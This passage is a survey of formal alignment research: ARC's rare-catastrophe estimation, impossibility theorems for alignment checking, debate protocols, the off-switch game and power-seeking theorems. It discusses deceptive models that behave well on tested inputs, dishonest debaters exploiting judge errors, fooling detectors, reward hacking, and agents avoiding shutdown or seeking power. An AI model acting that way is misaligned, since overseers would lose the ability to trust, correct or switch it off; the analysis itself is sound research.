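*Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a use for the explanations conjectured to exist. Suppose developers have a detector that marks an AI's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and they want to train the AI until catastrophes are extremely rare. To do this, they need to know how rare catastrophes already are. They could run the AI on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but this can't measure their probability if they are too rare to turn up.

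An explanation of the network could help developers estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the detector goes off only when three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds once in a million runs, a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ runs. The developers can estimate this by measuring each condition separately, which takes about three million runs, instead of waiting about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe.

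ARC's "matching sampling principle" generalizes the idea. It states that for every network architecture there exists an estimator such that, for every setting of the network's parameters, there exists an explanation π, not much longer than the list of parameters, with which the estimator meets three conditions for every tolerance ε:

1. It takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, or less.
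2. Its squared error is no larger than one would expect from averaging those 1/ε² outputs.
3. It is mechanistic.

As stated, the principle has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input, which acts as a question, and requiring the estimator to do well on average over random questions. There are about 10³⁰ possible 100-bit questions, for example, so an explanation the size of the network cannot list all the answers.

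The remaining difficulty is defining "mechanistic". Without the third condition the principle would be trivially true, since random sampling meets the other two. *Competing with sampling* gives an example instead of a formal definition. Suppose that a network takes 20-bit inputs, that a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and that the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has found nothing in the network that connects those hundred inputs with the other million. In June 2026 ARC published an account of its research by Michael Winer, who states the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule matters because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone tries.

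A talk called *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The principle is not yet a formal definition because it uses the word "mechanistic" without defining it. For now, ARC's researchers judge case by case whether a method is mechanistic, as they once judged whether a model knew something.

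Theorems are possible in particular cases, because anyone can inspect the method. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem for simple networks with random weights. Each layer of these networks multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to each resulting number. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

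The method describes the numbers at each layer by their averages, their covariances and, if necessary, higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the numbers depart from a normal distribution. It calculates each layer's description from the one before, without running any input through the network. Leaving out the highest cumulants amounts to presuming that there are no further correlations, which is again the presumption of independence.

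For networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, the method reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time of order

n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

At a width of 1,000, the method is about a thousand times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors, which worsen with depth. The theorem requires the fixed function to be a polynomial and ε² to be at most of order 1/n². In experiments with a more common function, on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the estimated events became rarer.

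*Competing with sampling* had also reported methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as estimating the permanent of a matrix with random entries of 1 or −1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on ARC's estimates for random networks. All these results are averages over random instances, and a random network has not learned anything. But the principle covers every setting of the parameters, including those that training produces. By late 2025, ARC had only partial results for trained networks, limited to two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

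### From the vault to the circuits

Much of the 2021 problem survives in ARC's current plan. Winer describes a procedure that would record each piece of structure as it forms in a network during training and add it to the explanation. An estimator would use the explanation to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would train the network to lower that probability. If the network learned that some chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, the explanation would include that fact, and the estimate would reflect it even if no human knew it. This use of the network's knowledge is the closest the plan comes to eliciting latent knowledge.

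The plan relies on watching training because looking at the finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If training could produce a network scrambled like this, no analysis of its weights would reveal its latent knowledge.

ARC has set aside the translation into human terms. A reporter answers a person's question about a diamond, while an estimator returns the average of a function that someone has already written down. In the vault, that function might be a detector that watches the footage and raises an alarm if the diamond disappears. If the thief's picture fools the detector, a perfect estimator will correctly find that the alarm almost never goes off.

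ARC hopes to detect good-looking results that come about for the wrong reasons. According to *Competing with sampling*, developers would first build a detector that the AI could fool only on purpose. They would then find an explanation for why the detector normally stays silent, flag any input on which it stays silent for some other reason, and train the AI to avoid both the detector's alarms and these flags. The picture in front of the lens would then be flagged, and nobody would need to decide what the predictor knew. But nobody has managed to state this hope as a conjecture, and Winer writes that he cannot begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly put the idea aside until it better understands why networks perform well at all. Winer adds that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and turning it into advice, and that continued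 failure to do so would be a serious warning sign.

Studying estimators instead of the vault problem makes results easier to check. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the vault problem as sensible philosophy that was hard to turn into experiments on current models, whereas anyone can run an estimator or read a proof to check whether it beats sampling. However, ARC's theorems concern the part of the plan that estimates how often an alarm goes off, and the problem of the hacked camera lies in the part that is still informal.

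Other researchers have applied the original question to language models. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the most common way to find out what a model knows is some version of asking it. The alternative is to train a probe on the model's internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues did to find out where a model placed its goal. Such a probe is a small reporter, so it too may learn to detect either what is true or what the people who labelled its training examples would believe.

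An experimenter can train the probe on easy questions and test it on harder ones that the labellers would get wrong but whose answers she knows. A probe that passes does more than reproduce its labellers' beliefs. She cannot run this test for the unknown fact about transistors, because she would have to know the fact herself.

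## Formal definitions of an aligned system

A model that reported everything it knew could still act badly, so a company about to release a system also wants to know whether the system as a whole is aligned. Brown and colleagues' definition requires knowing a person's reward function R, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Other definitions do not require anyone to know R. The most general one treats alignment as an unspecified property of a system's behaviour. Others define it as agreement between people and machines, as winning an argument in front of a human judge, or as deferring to a person who can switch the machine off.

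### Any property of behaviour

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) defines alignment using a function that gives every system a score between 0 and 1. It calls a system aligned if it scores at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. The score can depend on anything about how the system responds to its inputs, but not on how its program is written. Agarwal does not say what the score measures.

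This is already enough to apply Rice's theorem, an impossibility result that Henry Rice proved in 1953. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that for every non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has that property.

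A perfect alignment checker could be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes running, which Turing showed no algorithm can do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that no such checker can exist. To find out whether a program Q finishes, one would write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like a system known to be aligned. If Q finishes, the new program is aligned. If Q never finishes, the new program never responds, which we assume counts as misaligned. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore show whether Q finishes. If a system that never responds counts as aligned instead, the same argument works with a misaligned system in place of the aligned one.

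The proof needs one system that has the property and one that lacks it, so every step would still work if someone replaced "aligned" with "misaligned" or "always answers in French". The objection that alignment is vague therefore doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every exact definition that concerns behaviour and separates some systems from others. For the same reason, the theorem provides no information specific to alignment. Agarwal's model of a proper guarantee is a sorting algorithm, which people accept because they can prove that it puts every list in order. But Rice's theorem applies to sorting too. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program sorts correctly, yet programmers still prove that particular sorting programs do.

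In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey that includes Rice's theorem, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude that such results rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. That is right for an arbitrary system. Melo and colleagues reply that developers can instead start with a finite set of components and ways of combining them, then prove that every component has the desired property and that every combination preserves it. Any system built this way has the property, so developers don't need a general checker. Melo and colleagues' main example is the property that a system always finishes running. One layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so a stack of a hundred layers does too. An agent that calls the network in a loop might run forever, but a counter that stops the loop after a set number of calls restores the guarantee.

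This works for alignment only if combining aligned parts gives an aligned whole. One system may advise people to clean the bathroom with bleach and another may advise ammonia, and both may be harmless, but a system that combines their advice will lead people to mix the two, which produces a poisonous gas.

Melo and colleagues also describe a construction that works for any system that always finishes. A judge function checks each output before release, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed response that the judge accepts. The combined system is then aligned according to the judge function, even if the original system was not. But someone has to write a judge function that captures human values, and Melo and colleagues treat that as a separate problem.

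### Sound, complete and fast

Rice's theorem applies only to programs that can use unlimited memory. Agarwal acknowledges that the theorem does not cover today's language models, which have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. A developer could in principle check such a model on every possible input. Melo and colleagues make the same point about networks with fixed-length inputs, adding that an input of L bits gives 2^L cases to check. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ cases.

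For fixed-size models, the obstacle is time, because checking them exactly is NP-hard. Agarwal turns this into a trilemma, in which a checker can be any two of sound (it passes only aligned systems), complete (it passes all of them) and tractable (it stays fast as systems grow), but not all three. An exact solver is sound and complete, but may take exponentially long. A method that calculates cautious bounds on a network's output, layer by layer, is sound and fast, but leaves some good networks without a certificate. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both its inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The bounding method certified parts covering up to 49 percent of this region, and gave no verdict on parts covering 64 percent or more. A checker that passes everything is complete and fast, but not sound. Agarwal classes today's evaluations, such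 as benchmark scores and testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, as giving up soundness.

A separate argument for the trilemma is that tests can fail to distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one, however much computing power the tester has. Suppose a classifier takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of inputs, which means that θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x lies between 0.04 and 0.06. If a tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both classifiers output 1 every time. A sound tester cannot pass the misaligned classifier, so she has to reject the aligned one as well.

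More tests narrow the gap but do not close it. After n tests, some untested stretch is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned lies in the middle of that stretch, a sound tester wrongly rejects every classifier whose threshold is in the lower half. That half is at least 0.05 wide after 9 tests and at least 0.005 wide after 99.

But Agarwal chooses where to put the boundary after the tester has chosen her tests. In the example, the definition of "aligned" fixes the boundary at 0.05, so a tester who knows this needs only one test, at x = 0.05. If the output is 1, the threshold is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. If the output is 0, the threshold is 0.05 or more, so the classifier is misaligned unless the threshold is exactly 0.05. The argument also assumes that the tester sees only outputs, although a developer could read θ from the program. Both approaches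 are hard with a large network, because nobody knows in which situations it would begin to misbehave, and working out its behaviour from its weights is the NP-hard problem again. Agarwal's argument therefore applies best to a company that samples a model's behaviour without knowing where to look.

### Agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) defines alignment as approximate agreement among N agents, some human and some AI. The group has M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents begin with different beliefs about which state is the actual one, and they exchange messages. They are aligned when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected values differ by at most ε, with probability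 greater than 1 − δ.

The definition comes from the economist Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two rational agents must have the same opinion if they start from the same beliefs and each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. In 2005 Aaronson showed that two agents who start from the same beliefs can get within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages that depends only on ε and δ, however many states there are. Nayebi drops the assumption of shared starting beliefs, because nobody can expect an AI to start with the same beliefs as everyone it meets.

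To see what agreement costs, suppose that Ann knows one number between 0 and 1, a robot knows another, and the objective is their average. To come within about a thousandth of each other, they have to exchange around ten bits, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 values. Each halving of the tolerance costs roughly one more bit. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, N agents with M objectives must exchange a number of bits of order

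M N² log(1/ε),

even if they are perfectly rational, cooperate fully and have unlimited computing power.

The bound includes a factor of M, the number of objectives, because Nayebi constructs the objectives so that agreeing on one does not help with the others. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. By this bound, however, a thousand objectives at ten bits each would require a pair of agents to exchange 10,000 bits, about as much information as 200 words of plain text. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if people need a separate objective for every state of the world.

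The factor N² looks too large. In Nayebi's proof in the first version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), each agent holds a private number and the objective is proportional to the sum. Nayebi calculates how many bits one pair of agents must exchange and adds this up over all the pairs, but one message can serve many pairs. With 100 agents, 99 can send their numbers to the last one, who sends the total back to each, so everybody agrees after 198 messages. With a tolerance of a thousandth, this takes fewer than 4,000 bits, whereas ten bits for each of the 4,950 pairs would be 49,500.

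The number of possible states of the world, D, may matter more than the number of agents or objectives. Nayebi proves a larger lower bound on communication, which also grows in proportion to D, for agents whose messages change beliefs only gradually and who first reach a set of shared beliefs by a particular method. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. Agents with limited computing power learn about one another's beliefs by sampling, so if two of them disagree only about a hazard that has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up, they need on the order of a million samples to find out.

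Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking is inevitable in large worlds, and advises developers to concentrate their checks on situations where mistakes would be dangerous. The theorem supports the advice better than the inference, because it shows that samplers will miss some rare disagreement, but not that an AI will exploit it. Nayebi also gives an algorithm by which the agents always eventually agree, so the definition can be satisfied.

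Agents can agree without being aligned. A burglar and a householder, for example, can agree exactly on how bad a burglary would be for the householder. An objective can also specify which action is best, as Nayebi points out, but an agent may agree about the best action and then take another. Alignment doesn't always require agreement either, since passengers can want a pilot to land the plane safely without sharing her estimates of the wind. The definition also gives every agent the same objectives and lets them disagree only about the state of the world. To model two people who disagree about whether honesty matters more than kindness, one would have to treat the answer as an unknown fact.

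### Winning an argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue with each other in front of a person. Two debaters each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, and the person decides which of them said the most useful true things. One debater's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues hope that the true answer will win when both debaters argue as well as possible, even if the person could not have found it alone. This depends on a claim they call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

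To get a theorem, "AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Without help, this judge can settle only the questions in the class P. If a debater may propose a solution for the judge to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP, such as whether a large puzzle has a solution. If an opponent may reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "Is there a move to which every reply fails?" Each further turn adds another "is there" or "for every" to the question. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a chain of alternating moves, so the proof takes only a few lines.

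A debate between two players can let a weak judge settle a question that is too big for it, such as how many primes there are up to some number. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, though there are only six. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to split the total between 1 to 8 and 9 to 16. The true counts are four and two, so she has to lie about at least one half, and she says four and three. Bob picks the upper half. She splits it again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and he picks the second group. After two more rounds she is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and test 15. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the same debate takes about 100 rounds, and if Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob cannot win.

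But Bob can only point to the false half if he knows how many primes it contains. The theorem ensures that he does by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real systems lack. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem that can result, now called the obfuscated arguments problem, which had turned up in debate experiments.

For example, take a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime. Alice can still claim that it is prime, without knowing where its smallest factor is, by saying that there is no factor in the lower half of the range where the smallest factor would have to be, and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but nobody has a practical way to find the factor, so he has to guess which. He has to guess again each time the range is halved, about a thousand times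 in all, and his chance of being right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a debate between two AI systems, Alice and Bob, in front of a judge. Alice must write out her reasoning in full, in steps that a person could check one by one. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a person could settle the question by checking T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of work to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to the judge does not grow with T.

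Their theorem also replaces the algorithm that stood in for the person with an oracle, a black box that returns yes or no to any question. This partly answers Aaronson's complaint that the theorems about untrustworthy provers all start from a statement in mathematical form. The best known of them, IP = PSPACE, covers every question in PSPACE with a single prover, but it does not hold in general for computations that consult an oracle. Using two competing debaters avoids this problem because the judge consults the oracle only about the step in dispute. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended some single-prover methods to computations that consult an oracle.

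People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to exclude studies with clear flaws, and Alice estimates that three quarters of raters would find such a flaw in one study. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who find a flaw is close enough to her estimate.

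This works only if small changes in the raters' answers cannot change the conclusion much. If a conclusion depends on a hundred independent judgements all being "yes", lowering the chance of each "yes" from 100 to 99 percent lowers the chance of the conclusion to 37 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write K for the largest factor by which such changes can grow, and the number of questions for the judge grows with K². This number does not increase with the length of the argument, but in the published protocol it is about 20 million when K = 1. The researchers also proved a version of this theorem in the proof checker Lean.

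Requiring everything to be written out loses the main advantage of the prime-counting debate, which could settle a question whose full argument would be too long to write down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to dividing a claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to say which of his probabilities is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

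In the factoring example, Bob knows that exactly one of Alice's two claims is false, so he could give each a probability of one half. To win, Alice would have to show that one of these probabilities is too low. If she cannot find the factor either, she will be wrong as often as she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has.

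An honest Alice can win only if her argument is "stable", meaning that slightly different probabilities for its parts would not change the conclusion. A chain of a thousand steps that all have to be right is not stable, since a little doubt about each step adds up to a lot of doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare a stable argument to the case made by a programmer who cannot prove that her code works but can supply many tests, so that no single test matters much. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

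The first version of this theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

### Deferring to a person

One candidate for the short list of objectives that Nayebi recommends is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi develops this idea in a later paper. Turing mentioned the possibility of switching off a machine in a 1951 radio talk. Hadfield-Menell and others studied a simple version of the problem in their off-switch game, where a robot can act at once (in effect disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. As Nayebi summarizes their result, a rational robot leaves the switch working if it is uncertain how much the person would value the outcome and treats the person's decision as evidence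 about that.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows which value is true. If the robot acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to the person, who allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

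A robot that defers to a person who never errs does at least as well in expectation as one that acts or switches itself off, because the person picks the better of the two options in every case. Deferring is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain the action is good, deferring and acting are worth the same, so it has no reason to protect its off switch.

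Now let the person be wrong one time in ten, blocking some good actions and allowing some bad ones. The comparison depends on how confident the robot is:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

If the probability that the action is good is 0.6, the robot still gains by deferring, and it would do so until the person's error rate reached 43 percent, when switching itself off would become better. At 0.95, it does slightly better by acting, because the person's mistakes block good worth 0.95 on average, while their correct decisions prevent harm worth 0.9. If the true probability is 0.6 but the robot believes it is 0.95, the robot will act and the person will lose 2 on average, although deferring would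 have gained 4.6. The game therefore supports deference by a robot that recognizes its own uncertainty, but gives the weakest support when the robot is overconfident and most needs correcting.

The value of deferring also depends on the kind of errors the person makes. If the person approves everything, deferring gives −2, the same as acting. If the person stops every bad action but also blocks half of the good ones, deferring is still worth 3. A robot that believed the person was always wrong would do the opposite of whatever the person decided. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the robot cannot rule out that the person is always wrong from the person's decisions alone, so somebody has to give it an assumption about how people err.

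### The undefined person

The debate theorems and the off-switch game both model the person as a black-box judge. This partly answers the objection that alignment is too vague for theorems. The 2023 debate theorems hold for every function that could represent the judge, as long as the argument is not too sensitive to the judge's answers. These theorems are exact, and a computer can check a proof of them, even though nobody has defined good judgement.

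The drawback is that the correct answer is defined as whatever follows from the judge's answers, so in the theorem the judge cannot be wrong. If a misleading clause in a contract would fool every rater, their mistaken reading counts as correct. This makes the definition of "aligned" precise by moving the vagueness into the assumption that the judge's answers are worth trusting, which Shah called passing the buck.

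Moving the alignment problem into an assumption about human judgment can still be progress if the new problem is easier. Few people could reliably say whether a thousand-page contract serves the person who signs it. Many more could say whether one clause contradicts another, and a company could measure how often they are right by using clauses whose meaning a court has already settled. For an off-switch, a company could use past decisions with known results to estimate the person's error rate. People could then test the assumption, at least for ordinary questions.

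Debaters, however, choose which questions reach the judge. Suppose raters are wrong about one question in a thousand. An argument with a million steps may then have around a thousand places where a false step would fool them, and a dishonest debater needs only one. She can therefore win every debate, even though the raters are right about 99.9 percent of questions picked at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) list as an open problem whether debate can work when the oracle gives wrong answers on some limited set of questions. The existing theorems require the judge to be right about any question a clever opponent might pick, and measuring error rates on a sample cannot establish that.

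## What formalization gains and what it distorts

The theorems about debate specify how reliable the judge must be, but people who hear that "debate works" may never learn of that condition. Three other cases, about power, advice and encryption, show how formalization can clarify a question and then mislead people about the answer.

### The robot and its off switch

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro conjectured that advanced AI systems would try to survive and gather resources whatever their goals, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom developed the idea, now called instrumental convergence. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker objected that it projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues looked for a theorem that would clarify the dispute.

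One of their examples amounts to a robot in a hallway with three irreversible choices. It can switch itself off, enter the left room or enter the right room. The right room has two spots, and the robot can stay at either for good. The left room also has two, but the robot can stay at only one. It has to leave the other after each visit, so it can spend at most half its time at that spot.

Suppose the robot wants the highest average reward per step over an endless future. Then only five rewards matter, one for being off and one for each spot. Assigning the values 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 to them in every possible order gives 120 arrangements. The right room is the best choice in 60 of these, the left room in 30, and switching off in 30, so the robot does better by staying on in three quarters of the arrangements.

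A symmetry explains why the right room does so well. If the left room is better under some arrangement of rewards, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes the right room better, because the robot can do there everything it could do in the left and can also stay at the second spot. Each arrangement that favours the left room is therefore paired with a different one that favours the right, so at least as many arrangements favour the right room as the left. Similarly, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one spot in the right room shows that at least as many arrangements favour the right room as favour switching off.

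Turner and colleagues prove a general version for every finite environment and every set of rewards. Suppose an agent can end up in either of two separate groups of long-run outcomes, and one group contains a copy of the other under different labels. Then at least as many arrangements of the rewards put the best outcome in the group that contains the copy as put it in the other group. An "off" state that the agent can't leave is a single outcome, so agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, death leads to one game-over screen, while survival keeps thousands of outcomes open.

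They define a state's power as the average, over a range of reward functions, of the best reward per step that the agent could get from then on. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. The right room has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

Formalizing the argument exposed its assumptions. The robot needs no survival instinct, because the bias comes from the layout of the hallway. It does need patience, since a robot that cares only about its next reward is equally likely to prefer any of the three choices. The mathematics also shows that power-seeking is not always optimal, so its optimality is not true by definition. In another environment, one route leads to a place from which three destinations are within reach, while a shorter route leads directly to two of them. The longer route gives more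 power (3/4 against 2/3), but with random rewards it is the best choice only one time in three, because it is a detour for a robot that prefers either of the destinations on the shorter route.

### From reward functions to trained networks

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that neural networks trained by current methods could come to seek power, and cites the theorem as the formal statement of instrumental convergence. It correctly notes that the theorem concerns optimal policies for random reward functions, but the networks it discusses are not optimal, and nobody picks their rewards at random. Turner and colleagues had said that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But a page earlier, they had written that agents of the kind they studied would generally stop people from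 deactivating them if they could. A reader who remembers that sentence but forgets the conditions will think the theorem supports a much stronger claim than it does.

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the results, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that the theorem treats an agent as maximizing its reward function. In modern training, the reward mostly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and the finished network may pursue something else or nothing in particular. A 2022 sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality. It requires only that changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the agent's choices.

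A second complaint is that the number of possible outcomes with some property is a poor guide to what training produces. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner 2024) repeats an example about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums. There are 100 million possible sums, and among the functions that get all 992 right, the share that gets even half of the others right is too small to compute with standard tools. Someone who counted functions would predict that the network will memorize its examples and fail on everything else, yet such networks do learn to add. Turner was criticizing an argument that AI systems will probably scheme against their makers, but he included his own two papers on power among the "irrelevant counting arguments".

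The count also depends on how the modeller represents the environment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the robot can move between but never leave. There it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states and the two rooms have four spots between them, 96 percent of the ways to arrange 100 different rewards put the highest one in Dreamland. By the same reasoning, nearly every reward function now favours going to sleep, and designers could remove the danger by telling the robot about Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible robot would value all the sheep-counting states alike, but that gives up the assumption that every arrangement of rewards deserves equal weight, which the original result depends on.

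Thorstad makes the same point about people. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange these numbers give a crime the highest value, but that does not make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Turner and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

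In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similar verdict using decision theory. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes his result as showing that randomly picked desires bias an agent towards particular choices but do not guarantee them. In the hallway, a quarter of the arrangements still favour switching off. Thorstad reports that Gallow found a bias towards keeping options open, but doubted that it would lead an AI to disempower people, since disempowering them could close options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. *The Veto Variable* tries to avoid Gallow's objection by deriving an incentive without assuming any distribution over goals, but accepts that knowing an incentive's direction without its size is not enough to make a prediction.

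Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic. It finds some truth in instrumental convergence and states it more generally than the theorems do. But it also finds that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that agents seek power does not help predict what they will do. An AI choosing between a larger budget and a larger staff may be in such a situation.

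Despite these criticisms, the theorem still answers the sceptics by showing that an agent can have reasons to avoid shutdown without any human-like instinct. How often trained networks will act on such reasons depends on which goals training produces, and the theorem's model doesn't include training. Evidence about that has to come from experiments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites one in which language models fine-tuned to maximize their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions.

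### Advice that both sides can hear

Developers want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues begin *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (October 2026) with two requests to Claude Opus 5.5. When they asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they claimed to suspect that a coworker was planning to do this to them and asked what to expect, it listed tactics that a bully could also use.

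They ask whether a cleverer answer could help only sincere people. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which whatever one gains the other loses. An AI advises them without knowing who is asking. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

1. In every game, the AI gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, it does not give the attacker enough to work out his.
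3. The advice is public, along with everything needed to interpret it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, as well as any system of linear equations. It covers almost all games of this kind, and the exceptions have special coincidences in their payoffs.

For example, suppose a guard can protect either a house with valuables worth 1 or a shop with valuables worth 3, and a burglar picks one of them each night. The guard does best by protecting the shop on three nights in four, chosen at random, which limits the expected loss to 0.75 wherever the burglar goes. Once the burglar knows this, he can solve a single equation to find his own best strategy, which is to pick the shop one night in four. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which options the best strategies use. Advice that tells the defender her best strategy reveals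 those options, and the attacker then has only linear equations to solve.

The theorem turns a vague worry into a choice among three sacrifices, much as the certification trilemma does for checkers. A company can vet its users instead of advising the public, as AI companies already do when they first release their strongest models only to approved organizations. A chatbot could also ask follow-up questions that a victim could answer more easily than a bully, but a patient attacker may learn to imitate a victim. Or the company could make its advice less useful to everyone, which competition discourages.

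A simpler model shows how much the defender can lose. A treasure is hidden in one of two places, and the two players each search one place at the same time. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and players who find it together get 1/2 each. Without advice, each player gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it and shares it half the time, so she gets 3/4 on average. If it tells both players, they always share the treasure, and she gets 1/2 again.

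Mattsson and colleagues also describe a game in which public advice helps. It has four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the outcome, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If an AI announces the situation every time, the defender averages 1/2. Announcing it only when her choice matters raises her average to 3/4 and gives the attacker nothing he can use.

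Most conflicts between people are not pure. Two quarrelling coworkers, for example, both lose if their team falls apart. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but chose pure conflict because in such games "the definitions of helpfulness and harmfulness can be made precise". When they relax the assumption, a helpful AI can leave the person it is helping worse off. In one game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. Without the AI, the attacker settles for a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. A helpful AI announces her strength whenever she is strong, because this deters him from attacking at all. But he can then infer from the AI's silence that she is weak, and he responds with a major attack. Her average payoff falls to −3.5.

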